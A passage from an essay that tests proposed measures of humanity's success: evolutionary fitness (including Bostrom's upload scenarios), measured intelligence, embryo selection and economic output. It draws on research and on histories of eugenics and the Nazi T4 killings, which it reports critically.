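Bostrom considers this world worthless because it contains no one whose life could go well or badly. His objection isn't that machines have replaced people, since he thinks a conscious machine would matter as much as a conscious human.

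In the second scenario, the workers remain conscious, but love, humour, games, art and friendship no longer help anyone compete. The fittest way of life is endless repetitive work that makes tiny improvements to some measure of output.

Bostrom doubts that much play and art would survive as displays. A peacock's tail is useless in itself but shows that its owner is healthy enough to grow it, and human art may partly work in the same way. But many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads need not mate. Advanced beings could also prove their qualities more easily, for example by letting an auditor inspect them. And some displays, such as gang violence, are not worth preserving.

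These scenarios require only a modest difference in growth rates. If the conscious uploads grow in number by 1% a year and the unconscious systems by 2%, and the unconscious systems start as 1% of the total, they make up half of it after about 470 years and 99% after about 930. The number of conscious uploads never falls, but Bostrom would still regard the outcome as a disaster because the unconscious systems would be using resources that could have supported worthwhile lives.

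He considers two remedies. One is to prevent such competitors from arising. Careful copying might eliminate random errors, but new types could still emerge when minds learn, grow or combine modules, and some people alive now would probably take up outsourcing eagerly. Stopping this might require a static society in which nobody could experiment. He prefers the other remedy, which is to change which types are fittest. A society could tax outsourcing and subsidise conscious minds that keep their interests, so that the types that live well would also be the ones that multiply.

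Bostrom thinks markets would not do this on their own. The more powerful competitors might steal from the others, the values of the original population might drift, and everyone might want conscious life to continue but leave others to support it. A single country that adopted the policy would fall behind countries that did not. He concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could make it work. This could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a shared, self-enforcing moral code. He admits that a singleton could also make oppression global and permanent, and he doesn't claim that either scenario is likely.

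The scenarios are too speculative to guide population policy, but they are a fair test of a definition of success. A defender of the criterion can reply that the unconscious systems in the first scenario are not people, so the score is zero. That is sensible, but it means consciousness matters as well as the number of descendants. The reply does not address the second scenario, in which a vast number of conscious workers score very well. If the defender adds that the workers' lives must be worth living, the criterion becomes one about welfare.

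### Whether people aim at fitness

People do not appear to want fitness above everything else, which may weaken the case for it. Bostrom observes that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, and few men do. Among the Hutterites, a religious community that regards large families as a blessing, women had nine children on average, which shows that most couples have far fewer than they could. Birth rates have also fallen as living standards rose, first in rich countries and later in poorer ones. Explaining this decline may be the greatest challenge for any theory of human fertility, according to *Evolutionary Biology and Rational Choice in Models of Fertility* (Lam 2003).

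Parents with small families may still be maximising fitness, because they can invest more in each child and might end up with more great-grandchildren. Mace, in *When not to have another baby*, notes that an animal that bred as fast as it could would not succeed in the real world, because offspring also need care. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, report a trade-off between the number and quality of offspring among Finns of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when many children died young.

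Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested whether the same is true of a modern society. They began with 14,192 births at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, which left 13,672 people after losses and exclusions. They used national registers to find all these people's recorded descendants up to 2009. They also knew the social position of each person's parents and how many children those parents had. The parents had 3.2 children on average, and the people born in the hospital had 1.7.

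To estimate a person's long-term fitness, they calculated how many more children each living descendant could expect to have, given the descendant's age, sex and existing children. They multiplied each number by the descendant's relatedness to the person (0.5 for a child, 0.25 for a grandchild, and so on) and added up the results. A grandchild who could expect 1.2 more children would contribute 0.3.

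Children from small families had clear social advantages. Compared with people from families of seven or more children, those from families of one or two had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher and family incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher, after adjustment for the parents' social position and several features of the birth. They were also much more likely to go to university. Small families helped most where the parents were well off. Some of the advantage lasted to the original parents' great-grandchildren, but it faded, with the parents' family size explaining 2.0% of the variation in their children's education and 0.3% in that of their great-grandchildren.

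None of this led to more descendants. Long-term fitness rose roughly linearly with the number of children, even for the largest families, and the correlation between the two was 0.84. People in this cohort could have left far more descendants by having far more children, and there was no sign that their grandchildren would have survived, married or reproduced less as a result.

This is strong evidence against the idea that modern small families maximise fitness in the long run. But the study covers one generation in one part of Sweden, where a generous welfare state protected children from hardship, so the result may not hold everywhere. Goodman and colleagues also had no genetic data. They think their findings fit the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's explanation that people evolved to strive for wealth and status because these used to lead to more surviving children, and that people still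 strive for them although this link no longer exists.

People may be wrong to care more about their children's prospects than about the number of their descendants. But on McShea's view that success is what humans generally approve of, their choices count heavily against fitness as the criterion. A fitness criterion based on the study's formula would also give no weight to a 70-year-old grandmother who will have no more children, however much she suffers or enjoys her life. That is reasonable for predicting the spread of genes, but indefensible in a measure of how well humanity is doing.

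### The reply from human numbers

Some people reply that humans have still achieved what evolution selected for. People may care about sex, children and status instead of fitness, but these concerns have produced an enormous number of descendants. There are about 8.2 billion humans and perhaps 100,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees, so humans outnumber their closest relatives by at least 27,000 to one.

The reply corrects an exaggeration, since contraception has not yet made humans rare, and human wants and reproductive success went together for most of history. It is weaker as a claim about evolution. Selection favours gene variants that outdo rival variants in the same population, and it can favour a variant that makes the whole species less numerous. The total number of humans therefore doesn't measure what selection promotes, and by that count some insect species are more successful than humans.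 Evolution also involves more than selection. McShea argues that diversity and complexity tend to increase without it, as accidental differences build up. And if humanity died out next century, its present numbers would look like a brief peak.

Even if the reply is right that humans are evolution's greatest success, chickens would still have a good claim to second place, and hardly anyone thinks their numbers show how well they are doing.

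## Measured intelligence

Many people would say that intelligence is why humans have succeeded where chickens have not. Psychologists have tested intelligence for more than a century, so a criterion based on it can use an existing score, the intelligence quotient (IQ).

### How testers calculate an IQ

An IQ test may ask people to define words, repeat a list of digits backwards, do arithmetic, and pick the shape that completes a pattern. People who do well on one kind of question tend to do well on the others, so psychologists combine the results and often treat the total as a measure of a single general ability.

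If a 30-year-old answers 41 questions correctly on a test, that number means little without something to compare it with. The publisher therefore first gives the test to a *norm sample*, a group that resembles the wider population.

1. The tester compares her with people of about her age in the norm sample and finds that she did better than 84% of them.
2. On a bell curve, 84% of people fall below the point one standard deviation above the average.
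3. The scale puts the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so her IQ is 100 + 15 = 115.

About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2% score above 130. The word "quotient" comes from an older method, which divided a child's mental age by the child's real age. A ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 12 ÷ 10 × 100 = 120.

IQ is a relative measure, and its average stays at 100 because publishers reset it whenever they test a new norm sample. "Raise humanity's IQ" is therefore a definite goal only if someone picks a particular test and keeps the norms of a particular year.

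Even with fixed norms, the units are a problem. Suppose two villages take the same test. In the first, half the people answer 20 questions correctly and half answer 40. In the second, everybody answers 29. The first village has the higher average score, 30. But if it takes a bigger improvement in ability to get from 20 to 29 than from 29 to 40, the second village has the higher average ability. Converting the scores to IQs doesn't help, because the conversion is based on how common each score is, not on how much ability separates one score from the next. So intelligence can pass the first question only after several choices that can't be settled by testing.

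### The Flynn effect

When people take an old intelligence test, they usually do better than the original norm sample did. James Flynn documented this systematically in the 1980s, and it became known as the Flynn effect. According to *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, two large meta-analyses estimated the gain at about three IQ points per decade over the past century. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* gives the same rate for the United States and mentions gains of seven or eight points per decade in some other countries.

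At a gain of three IQ points per decade, norms set 50 years apart differ by 15 points, or one standard deviation. This would be the difference if the average person answered 30 questions correctly in 1970 and 36 in 2020, with a standard deviation of 6 in both years.

| Correct answers | IQ on 1970 norms | IQ on 2020 norms |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 115 | 100 |
| 30 | 100 | 85 |

The same person with the same 36 answers is well above average on one set of norms and exactly average on the other. The average person of 1920 would score about 70 on the norms of 2020, roughly the traditional cut-off for intellectual disability. Flynn saw that these scores could not mean half the adults of 1920 were intellectually disabled, so at least some of the gain must be something other than intelligence in the everyday sense.

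Wicherts and colleagues (2004) tested whether the scores of different generations measure the same thing. If only ability had changed, two people of equal ability, one from each generation, should do equally well on every part of the test. This did not hold in any of the five Dutch, Danish and Estonian data sets they checked, which included Estonian schoolchildren tested some sixty years apart. Scores on some parts had risen by more or less than any change in the underlying abilities could explain. This can happen if a once rare word becomes common, or if children get used to puzzles like those in the test. More generally, Beaujean (2014) points out that comparing average scores gives only first-glance evidence of a change in ability, because the properties of the questions can change while ability stays the same.

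In several countries the gains have since stopped or reversed. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites one review that found declines in seven European countries and a later synthesis that found them in thirteen countries on several continents. The best evidence on the cause comes from Norway, where nearly all young men used to take a test for military service. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) found that scores rose among men born up to about 1975 and fell among those born later. They found the same pattern when they compared brothers, who have the same parents, so neither immigration nor a change in which parents have the most children can explain it. Something in the environment must have changed, though comparing brothers can't show what.

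Later work makes it less clear that Norwegians became less intelligent. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports that the decline was sharp in arithmetic and vocabulary, and that one group of researchers blames digital calculators and outdated word lists. It also describes a recent study of the Norwegian armed forces suggesting that the changes may be due more to changes in the test's properties and in people's cognitive specialisation. Results elsewhere are mixed. In German-speaking countries, scores on one reasoning test were flat between 2001 and 2011 and then rose again.

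IQ is an awkward measure of whether humanity is succeeding. Scores measured against a fixed norm would show about a century of progress followed, in some countries, by decline, but part of that decline may only reflect less practice at doing long division by hand.

### Why intelligence is worth having

The best argument for intelligence is that it helps with almost any aim. A surgeon, a farmer and a parent want different things, but each benefits from noticing mistakes early, learning from them and planning ahead. Even a society that doesn't yet know what it wants can expect to do better with more intelligence, because it may need that intelligence to work out its aims.

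The tests, for all their faults, do predict things people care about:

- *Schooling and income.* Strenze's 2007 meta-analysis found a correlation of about 0.56 between intelligence and education and about 0.2 between intelligence and income. The second figure means that differences in test scores account for only about 4% of the differences in income.
- *Health.* Calvin and colleagues (2017) followed Scottish people who had taken a test at age 11 in 1947. By the age of 79, those who had scored one standard deviation higher had about a 25% lower risk of having died of coronary heart disease.

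Part of the correlation between intelligence and education may arise because schooling raises IQ. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of schooling raises IQ by one to five points. More intelligent people may also earn more partly because they beat other applicants to jobs, in which case raising everyone's intelligence would not necessarily make everyone richer. This concern applies less to the link with health, because one person's good health doesn't make anyone else less healthy.

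Bostrom and Toby Ord offered an argument for enhancement in 2006 called the reversal test. Someone who thinks it would be bad to make people more intelligent should ask whether it would be good to make them less intelligent. Hardly anyone thinks it is good, for example, that lead poisoning lowers children's intelligence. If both changes seem bad, that person has to explain why the present level is about the best one, and otherwise may simply be attached to the way things are. A critic might have an explanation, such as the disruption that the change itself would cause.

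The reversal test gives a good reason to want more intelligence than people have now. It doesn't say what the intelligence is for.

### Two equally intelligent societies

Two societies of ten million people could have the same distribution of scores on the same test, with the same norms. In the first, the majority keeps a minority as slaves. Its engineers design prisons that nobody escapes from, and its psychologists work out which punishments people fear most. In the second, people with the same talents build hospitals and work out how to treat depression. Any criterion based only on measured intelligence ranks the two societies as equal, even though intelligence has made the first one worse by making its system of slavery more effective.

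A high IQ score and extreme cruelty can go together. Gustave Gilbert, the prison psychologist at the Nuremberg trials, tested 21 of the leading Nazi defendants, and all scored above average, from 106 to 143. This doesn't show that intelligence makes people cruel, since people who reach the top of any government are probably cleverer than average. Careful reasoning sometimes exposes bad excuses, so someone who defends intelligence as the criterion may be partly right to say that really intelligent people would see that slavery is wrong. But if they answer that the Nazi leaders lacked *true* intelligence, the word now includes moral goodness, which no IQ test measures.

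One argument for using measured intelligence as the criterion is that understanding the world is good in itself, as many objective list theories hold. But an IQ score measures a capacity, and someone with a great capacity for understanding may understand little if they spend their life in a cell with nothing to read. If understanding is what matters, the criterion should count what people come to understand. Its defenders would also have to explain why understanding should outweigh friendship or freedom from pain.

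Maximizing the score makes these problems worse. Bostrom's scenario of an economy run by intricate, unconscious systems might contain more intelligence than any human society ever has, with nobody to benefit from it. The fourth question arises even without such a scenario. People with severe intellectual disabilities contribute little to an average IQ, however happy or miserable they are, and the average rises if fewer of them exist. Governments acted on much the same reasoning in the twentieth century.

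### From Galton to *Buck v. Bell*

Francis Galton argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that talent runs in families. He had no intelligence tests, so he counted how many eminent men had eminent relatives. He found far more than chance would produce and attributed this mainly to heredity, although the sons of judges, for example, also had money, schooling and connections. He thought well-chosen marriages over several generations could produce a highly gifted race, and in 1883 he coined the word "eugenics" for improving human stock.

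The first practical intelligence test was designed to identify schoolchildren who needed special teaching. The French psychologist Alfred Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon published it in 1905 as a set of thirty tasks. They warned that the scale only put children in order and did not strictly measure intelligence, since intellectual qualities can't be laid end to end like lengths. In 1909 Binet attacked what he called the "brutal pessimism" of people who believed a child's intelligence was fixed. He thought training could increase it.

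American psychologists adopted the test and largely ignored the warnings. Henry Goddard, who brought it to the United States, believed that a single inherited factor caused most "feeble-mindedness", and campaigned to stop people with low scores from having children. Several states had already begun to sterilise people in institutions, and in 1924 Virginia passed a law that allowed it.

Virginia chose Carrie Buck as the test case for its sterilization law. Her foster parents had sent her to a state institution at 17, after she became pregnant. She later said their nephew had raped her. Her mother already lived there. Carrie, by then 18, scored a mental age of nine on a version of Binet's test. A social worker thought her baby daughter Vivian looked "not quite normal" at about seven months. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough" in *Buck v. Bell*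 (1927), in which the Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one.

The facts were also wrong. The historian Paul Lombardo later found that Vivian had made her school's honour roll before she died at eight, and that Carrie's lawyer was an ally of the institution and hardly defended her. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws. Germany passed its own law in 1933, sterilised about 400,000 people, and later killed people whom officials judged unable to work. The Supreme Court has never expressly overruled *Buck v. Bell*.

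The eugenicists' main forecast also failed. They feared that average intelligence would fall because less intelligent people had more children. *Lead Poisoning and Intelligence* describes how the Eugenics Society and another body urged researchers to test nearly every 11-year-old in Scotland in 1932 and again in 1947. The researchers gave the same test to 87,498 children and then to 70,805, and the average score rose substantially. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* quotes a recent review that still warns of economic decline and civil instability if the trend continues, but it also presents Swedish records of men born between 1951 and 1967, which show that men with higher scores had more children. Results differ between countries, and a study from Iceland suggests the opposite.

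Suppose the science behind forced sterilisation had been right, and sterilising Carrie Buck had raised average intelligence by a tiny amount. If success consists of measured intelligence, Virginia would have improved the world, and what it did to her wouldn't count against that. People who value intelligence can still reject forced sterilisation, and can fairly say that the wrong was coercion, made worse by bad science. But to call it a wrong, they have to appeal to some other value, such as Buck's freedom or her wish for more children.

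### Selecting embryos

Parents can now pay to select embryos for predicted intelligence. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos, and a doctor usually transfers one of them. A company reads each embryo's DNA and calculates a *polygenic score*, which adds up the tiny estimated effects of a great many genetic variants. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score, without any change to its DNA.

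In September 2026 the American company Nucleus Genomics announced a model that it said could "optimize" embryos for 14 IQ points. MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026) explains that this is the expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos, not the gain for any child. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports, from the company's own white paper, that choosing the top embryo instead of an average one adds about 7 points with ten embryos and about 5 with five. A 2019 study in *Cell* had estimated these gains at about 3 and 2.5 points.

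The company's figures are at least consistent with each other. It claims that its score explains about 19% of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings. If embryos from one couple have about half the variance in ability of the whole population, the calculation is:

- Standard deviation of predicted IQ among the embryos: 15 × √(0.19 × 0.5) = 4.6 points
- Expected lead of the best of ten over the average: 1.54 × 4.6 = 7.1 points
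- Expected lead of the best of five: 1.16 × 4.6 = 5.3 points

The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of five lies 1.16 above it. Each extra embryo therefore adds less than the one before. The older essay *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* put the upper limit for the best of ten at 9 points, assuming that common genetic variants could eventually explain at least 33% of the variance in test scores.

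The score does not account for most of the difference in intelligence between siblings. Even with an average gain of 7 points, on the same assumptions, the top-ranked embryo would turn out more intelligent than a randomly chosen one of the other nine only about seven times in ten. In September the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately tell which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal.

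The 19% is also open to doubt. Researchers build these scores mostly from data on unrelated people, and Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* explains that people with similar genes also tend to share regions and social circumstances. A score can therefore partly reflect those circumstances rather than biology. Embryos from one couple would grow up in the same family, so that part of the prediction is useless for choosing between them. The Niche's *Nucleus Genomics faces criticism as it and other firms promise embryo optimization* (2025) quotes the warning that headline results will be large overestimates unless someone has checked the scores within families. Nucleus says it has checked its score on about 40,000 siblings, but they were all of European ancestry, and such scores usually predict less well for people of other ancestries.

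Selecting embryos for one trait can change others. Some genetic variants that go with higher test scores also go with autism and anorexia, so critics fear that parents could raise those risks without knowing it. People who sell genetic scores for IQ report that, among several thousand American children, higher scores went with fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder and no significant increase in autistic traits. However, they have not fully published how they calculate the score, so outsiders cannot check how well it predicts. In British siblings, they found that a score one standard deviation higher went with 0.15 standard deviations more education and 0.10 more family income, but they found no significant link with general happiness. The study may have been too small to detect one, but parents who mainly want a happy child have little reason so far to pay for the test. Parents who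 choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ will also often pass over the one with the lowest risk of heart disease.

Defenders of embryo scoring reasonably point out that parents with ten embryos must choose somehow, and that choosing at random isn't obviously more ethical than choosing with information. The philosopher Julian Savulescu has argued since 2001 that parents should select the child they expect to have the best life. Parents already buy tutoring and move for better schools, and few people want to ban that. Axios (2025) reports the view that banning or even discouraging embryo scoring starts to become paternalistic. Defenders can add that complaints about accuracy will weaken as the scores improve, and the rise since 2019 suggests they may.

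The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), the main American professional body for fertility doctors, disagrees, at least for now. In December 2025 it called the screening unproven and said doctors should not use it clinically. Its ethics committee adds, in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026), that nobody should use it to select nonmedical traits. Other objections would remain even if the predictions were perfect. The bioethicist J. Benjamin Hurlbut told Axios that he worries about a parent-child relationship that begins with an evaluation. *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening* (Waters, Graham and colleagues, 2025), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that the practice stigmatises disability and erodes unconditional love. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) argues that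 it pressures parents to make their children compete from the first moments of life.

Fechtel's worry is strongest where intelligence benefits a child by putting them ahead of others. If every couple's child gained 7 IQ points, getting into Harvard would be just as hard. The worry is weaker where intelligence leads to discoveries that everybody can use. The Flynn effect also added roughly 7 points every 23 years, through changes that reached children who already existed.

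Embryo selection raises average IQ because parents have one child instead of another, not because any child becomes more intelligent. Whether that makes the world better depends on how the two children's lives would go, and their IQs are only weak evidence about that.

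## Capacity for work and economic output

People value intelligence partly because it makes them more productive, and economists measure production more directly than psychologists measure intelligence. A criterion of success based on work could use any of three quantities:

- *Human capital* is what people are able to produce, given their health, skills and experience.
- *Productivity* is what they produce in an hour of work.
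- *Gross domestic product* (GDP) is the market value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year. "Final" leaves out things like a bakery's flour, because the price of the bread already includes it.

GDP equals productivity multiplied by hours worked, so a country can raise its GDP by working more hours, without becoming more productive. It can also become more productive while producing less. If one worker produces $60 an hour and another $20, average productivity is $40. If the second loses her job, productivity rises to $60 and output falls.

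### The Human Capital Index

In *A new index to measure a country's human capital*, the World Bank defines human capital as everything that makes people productive. Its first index, published in 2018, covered human capital only up to age 18. The current version, the Human Capital Index Plus (HCI+), estimates how much human capital a child born today will accumulate by age 65 if conditions in her country stay as they are. The highest possible score is 325, with 50 points for health, 188 for education and 87 for employment (World Bank, *The Human Capital Index Plus 2026*, 2026).

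The World Bank's *Reproducibility Package for the Human Capital Index Plus* gives the full formula, which in points is:

- Health = 32.64 × (share of 15-year-olds who will reach 60) + 17.34 × (share of children under five who are not stunted, meaning far too short for their age)
- Education = 12 × (expected years of pre-primary and school) × (average test score ÷ 625) + 64 × (share who complete higher education, capped at 50%)
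- Employment = 7 × (r × W − 1.25 × N) for ages 18 to 24, plus T × (r × W − 1.25 × N) for ages 25 to 64

W is the share of the age group in work and N the share out of work, leaving out young people in higher education. T is half the number of years people can expect to live between 25 and 64, so it is at most about 20. The learning rate r is how much a year of work adds to a person's skills. For the younger group it is 3.9 points in a wage job and 2.0 in other work, such as self-employment. For the older group it is 3.0 and 1.8. Each year out of work lowers skills by 1.25 points.

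*Vietnam's HCI+ 2026 Ranking Signals Stronger Workforce for Investors* (Sedzro, 2026) gives most of the inputs for Viet Nam. Two of the lines below are what remains of the published education and employment scores after the other lines are subtracted. The line for older workers assumes that 2% of the labour force is unemployed.

- Health: 32.64 × 0.872 + 17.34 × 0.808 = 42.5
- School: 12 × 11.0 × 485 ÷ 625 = 102.4
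- Higher education: 64 × 0.198 = 12.7
- Pre-primary (remainder): 8.7
- Work at 25 to 64: 18.6 × (2.43 × 0.86 − 1.25 × 0.14) = 35.6
- Work at 18 to 24 (remainder): 13.9
- Total: 215.8, or 216 after rounding

The World Bank's *Viet Nam* also gives 216, although the figure in the findings brief is 214. For small differences, one point corresponds to about 1% higher future earnings. The effect compounds over larger gaps, so a child in Viet Nam can expect e^(2.16 − 3.25), or about 34%, of the productivity of a child who grows up where every input is at its maximum.

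The index is therefore fairly well defined and measurable, but its weights are less certain. Estimates of the return to a year of good schooling range from 9% to 12% in the studies behind it, and the World Bank chose 12%. Using 9% would lower Viet Nam's score by about 28 points. The weights are also based on what employers pay for, so a skill that nobody pays for has no value in the index, however much it adds to someone's life.

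### The case for output

The best argument for output is that it pays for most other things people want, including hospitals, schools, clean water and safe roads. A society that produces very little can't provide them, whatever its values. The average health score in the HCI+ is 36 in low-income countries, 39 in lower-middle-income, 45 in upper-middle-income and 46 in high-income countries.

Across countries, life expectancy has a correlation of about 0.8 with the logarithm of income per person, so each doubling of income goes with a roughly similar gain in years. An extra $1,000 a year therefore goes with a large gain in a poor country and almost none in a rich one. Income per person in the United States is about three times that in Costa Rica, but life expectancy in 2023 was 79.3 years in the United States and 80.8 in Costa Rica, according to the United Nations' 2024 estimates. Viet Nam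 and South Africa have similar incomes, but people live about eight years longer in Viet Nam, largely because HIV has killed so many South Africans.

Some of the correlation between income and life expectancy arises because healthy people earn more. The demographer Samuel Preston, who described the curve in 1975, also estimated that rising incomes explained only 10% to 25% of the worldwide gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Most of the gain came from changes that helped countries at any given income, such as better medicine and public health. Higher output probably made those changes easier to pay for, but two countries with the same output can use it very differently.

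A second argument is that output can be compared across countries, because statisticians in nearly every country follow common rules for calculating GDP and can adjust it for differences in prices. In 2023 the ten most productive countries produced more than 30 times as much per hour of work as the ten least productive, according to the World Bank. Few other proposed criteria can be used to measure such a large gap so reliably.

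### Kuznets's warning

Simon Kuznets, the economist who did most to develop these figures, warned against using them as a measure of welfare. In 1932 Senator Robert La Follette had the US Senate commission a report on national income, a close relative of GDP, and Kuznets led the work. La Follette thought federal spending could help end the Depression, but *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2020) explains that the government lacked the information to decide where to direct it.

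In *National Income, 1929-32* (1934), his report for the U.S. Department of Commerce, Kuznets cautioned that one can hardly infer a nation's welfare from its national income. PRIME's *Origins of National Income* quotes two inferences he thought far too common: that if income falls by 30%, welfare falls correspondingly, and that a nation with twice the income of another is twice as well off. He thought such statements could be true only with "a host of 'ifs'". He also pointed out that the figures don't measure how hard or unpleasant it is to earn the income.

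Unpaid work is one of the largest omissions from GDP. If two neighbours who look after their own children start paying each other $20,000 a year to swap, GDP rises by $40,000, though neither family has more money and the children get no more care. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2018 that people do 16.4 billion hours of unpaid care work a day, equivalent to two billion people working eight-hour days, and that women do about three-quarters of it. GDP also leaves out leisure, except for what people spend on it.

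GDP also counts repairs as production without subtracting the damage. Suppose a storm destroys $10 billion worth of houses and builders replace them the next year. GDP includes the $10 billion of building work, but people only have the houses they had before. The rebuilding may not raise GDP overall, since the builders might otherwise have built something else. But a country that spends $10 billion replacing houses can have the same GDP as one that spends it on additional houses, and the second country is better off. *Net* domestic product subtracts ordinary wear and tear from GDP, but not disaster losses, which the standard accounts record separately.

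*The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* quotes Kuznets's 1937 proposal to subtract from output any spending on armaments and other things that do people a disservice. It also quotes the economist Diane Coyle, who explains that he lost because the American government was soon preparing for war. The government wanted to know how much the country could produce and did not want weapons to count as a reduction in output.

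GDP measures production well, but it is a mistake to treat it as a measure of how well people live. Some people propose replacing it with several measures to correct this, but they then have to decide how much each one counts.

### Thirty hours or sixty

Suppose two societies have equally skilled workers who produce $50 an hour, work 48 weeks a year and sleep eight hours a night. They differ only in how many hours a week they work.

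| | First society | Second society |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per week | 30 | 60 |
| Output per hour | $50 | $50 |
| Output per worker per year | $72,000 | $144,000 |
| Waking hours left per week | 82 | 52 |

The second society is twice as successful as the first by GDP, but the two are equal by productivity. They would also have the same HCI+ score, because the index measures whether people work, not how long. None of the three measures includes the value of the first society's 30 additional free hours a week, which parents could spend with their children.

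In a very poor society, the extra income might be worth the longer hours. At $2 an hour, it could be the difference between eating enough and going hungry. But judged by GDP, the longer hours would be better at any level of wealth, even if everybody already had more than they could use and hated the extra work.

Maximising output might not mean working people to death, since exhausted people produce less, but it could still mean longer hours than they would choose. The economist John Pencavel found that British munitions workers in the First World War produced little more in a 70-hour week than in a 56-hour week. Even 56 hours is far more than most people would choose if they could live comfortably by working 30. A better defence of output as the criterion is to add the money value of leisure to it. This allows a fair comparison between long and short hours, but it requires knowing what an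 hour of free time is worth to people, which GDP doesn't measure.

### Whose lives affect the score

The HCI+ gives little weight to some people's health. Its survival rate covers ages 15 to 60, and the World Bank acknowledges that the index has no direct measure of adult illness. Illness affects the score when it kills people before 60 or keeps them out of work, so a cure for arthritis that relieved millions of 75-year-olds would leave the score unchanged.

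Unpaid carers lower the score on the Human Capital Index Plus. Women score about 20 points less than men worldwide, although they do slightly better on health and education. The World Bank's *Five things you can learn from the new Human Capital Index Plus* attributes the gap mainly to employment. The gap is useful to know about if women want jobs and can't get them. But the index subtracts the same 1.25 points for a year someone spends looking after a disabled child as for a year she spends out of work against her will.

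GDP includes purchases by people who can't work and the cost of any paid care they receive, so improving their care can raise it. But a nurse's wage adds the same amount whether her patient recovers or suffers, and the recovery itself affects GDP only if it changes what somebody buys or produces.

### Age weights in the measurement of disease

A dispute in public health shows how people's usefulness to others can enter a measure that isn't about output. A *disability-adjusted life year* (DALY) is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Researchers developed it in the early 1990s to compare diseases. At first, a year counted for more at some ages than at others, according to the formula:

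weight at age x = 0.1658 × x × e^(−0.04x)

Under this weighting, a year lived at age 5 counted as 0.68, a year at 25 as 1.52, and a year at 70 as 0.71. A year lost to illness at 25 therefore counted more than twice as much as one lost at 70.

Christopher Murray, the physician and economist who led the work, defended the weights in *Quantifying the Burden of Disease* (1994). He argued that children and many old people depend on young and middle-aged adults for emotional and practical support as well as money, so illness in those adults harms more people. He rejected weights based on earning power, which would also have favoured the rich, and he did not claim that a year matters more to a 25-year-old than to a 70-year-old. Defenders added that the weights favour no group over a whole lifetime, since everyone who lives long enough passes through all the ages.

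The economists Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson objected in a 1997 review that this still values people's health by what they do for others. If that justifies giving more weight to a 25-year-old, it seems to also justify giving more weight to a doctor or a mother of five than to other people of the same age. Murray could answer that a practical measure has to ignore most such differences, but that doesn't explain why it should include age.

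The Global Burden of Disease study dropped the weights in the edition published in 2012, after consulting philosophers, ethicists and economists. Its researchers decided that a DALY should measure only lost health, with its social value argued separately. Governments can still give priority to illnesses that leave children without parents, but they have to defend that choice openly.

### Capacity for work and the T4 killings

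The Nazi regime used capacity for work to decide whom to murder. Between January 1940 and August 1941, it killed more than 70,000 patients from psychiatric hospitals and care homes in a programme later called Aktion T4. After an official halt, the killings continued less openly. Gedenkstätte Bernburg's *Zwangssterilisation, „Euthanasie“ und „Sonderbehandlung 14 f 13“ unter dem NS-Regime* reports that the regime murdered more than 200,000 people by gas, drugs or starvation, mainly those it considered unfit for work.

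Staff at each institution filled in a form for every patient who met the reporting criteria. One such form, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images, required a detailed description of the patient's labour productivity. The programme's medical assessors then decided who would die, usually without seeing the patient. Some hospital directors thought the government wanted to draft patients for war work. Hoping to keep their best workers, these directors understated the patients' abilities, and so condemned some of them to death.

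Historians knew little about the individual victims until after 1989, when almost 30,000 of their files turned up in an archive of the East German secret police, according to *Zur bürokratischen Abwicklung eines Massenmords* (2005). Researchers in Heidelberg compared a sample of about 3,000 victims with survivors from the same institutions. The two groups differed most in their capacity for work. Staff had recorded far more of the survivors as productive workers, and this mattered more than whether a patient's illness was supposedly hereditary. Disruptive behaviour and long stays also increased the risk of being killed. But the regime murdered Jewish patients whether or not they could work.

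Officials also calculated that the killings would save about 885 million Reichsmarks on food and care over ten years, according to statistics found at the Hartheim killing centre in 1945.

The age weights were nothing like the killings. Murray and his colleagues wanted to reduce disease at every age, gave some weight to every year of life, and never suggested harming anyone. If they made a mistake, it was in how they compared benefits. Valuing output does not commit anyone to murder either. But, as with forced sterilisation, anyone who calls the killings wrong has to appeal to a value other than output, in this case the right to live.

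### Work as a means

Aristotle gives a more general reason not to treat output as the final criterion. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he argues that wealth can't be the good that people are looking for, because it is useful only for the sake of something else. In the *Politics* he adds that a household needs only a limited amount of wealth for a good life, but people who treat money as the goal see no limit to how much they should acquire. He gives the example of Midas, who turned everything he touched into gold and could no longer eat.

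In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that in a hundred years people in the leading countries would be four to eight times richer and might need to work only 15 hours a week. They would then be free to value ends above means. He mocked people who always put off enjoyment for a later purpose, comparing them to a man who loves only his cat's kittens, then only the kittens' kittens, and so on forever. But he thought people would have to keep treating greed as useful for another century, because it would lead them out of poverty.

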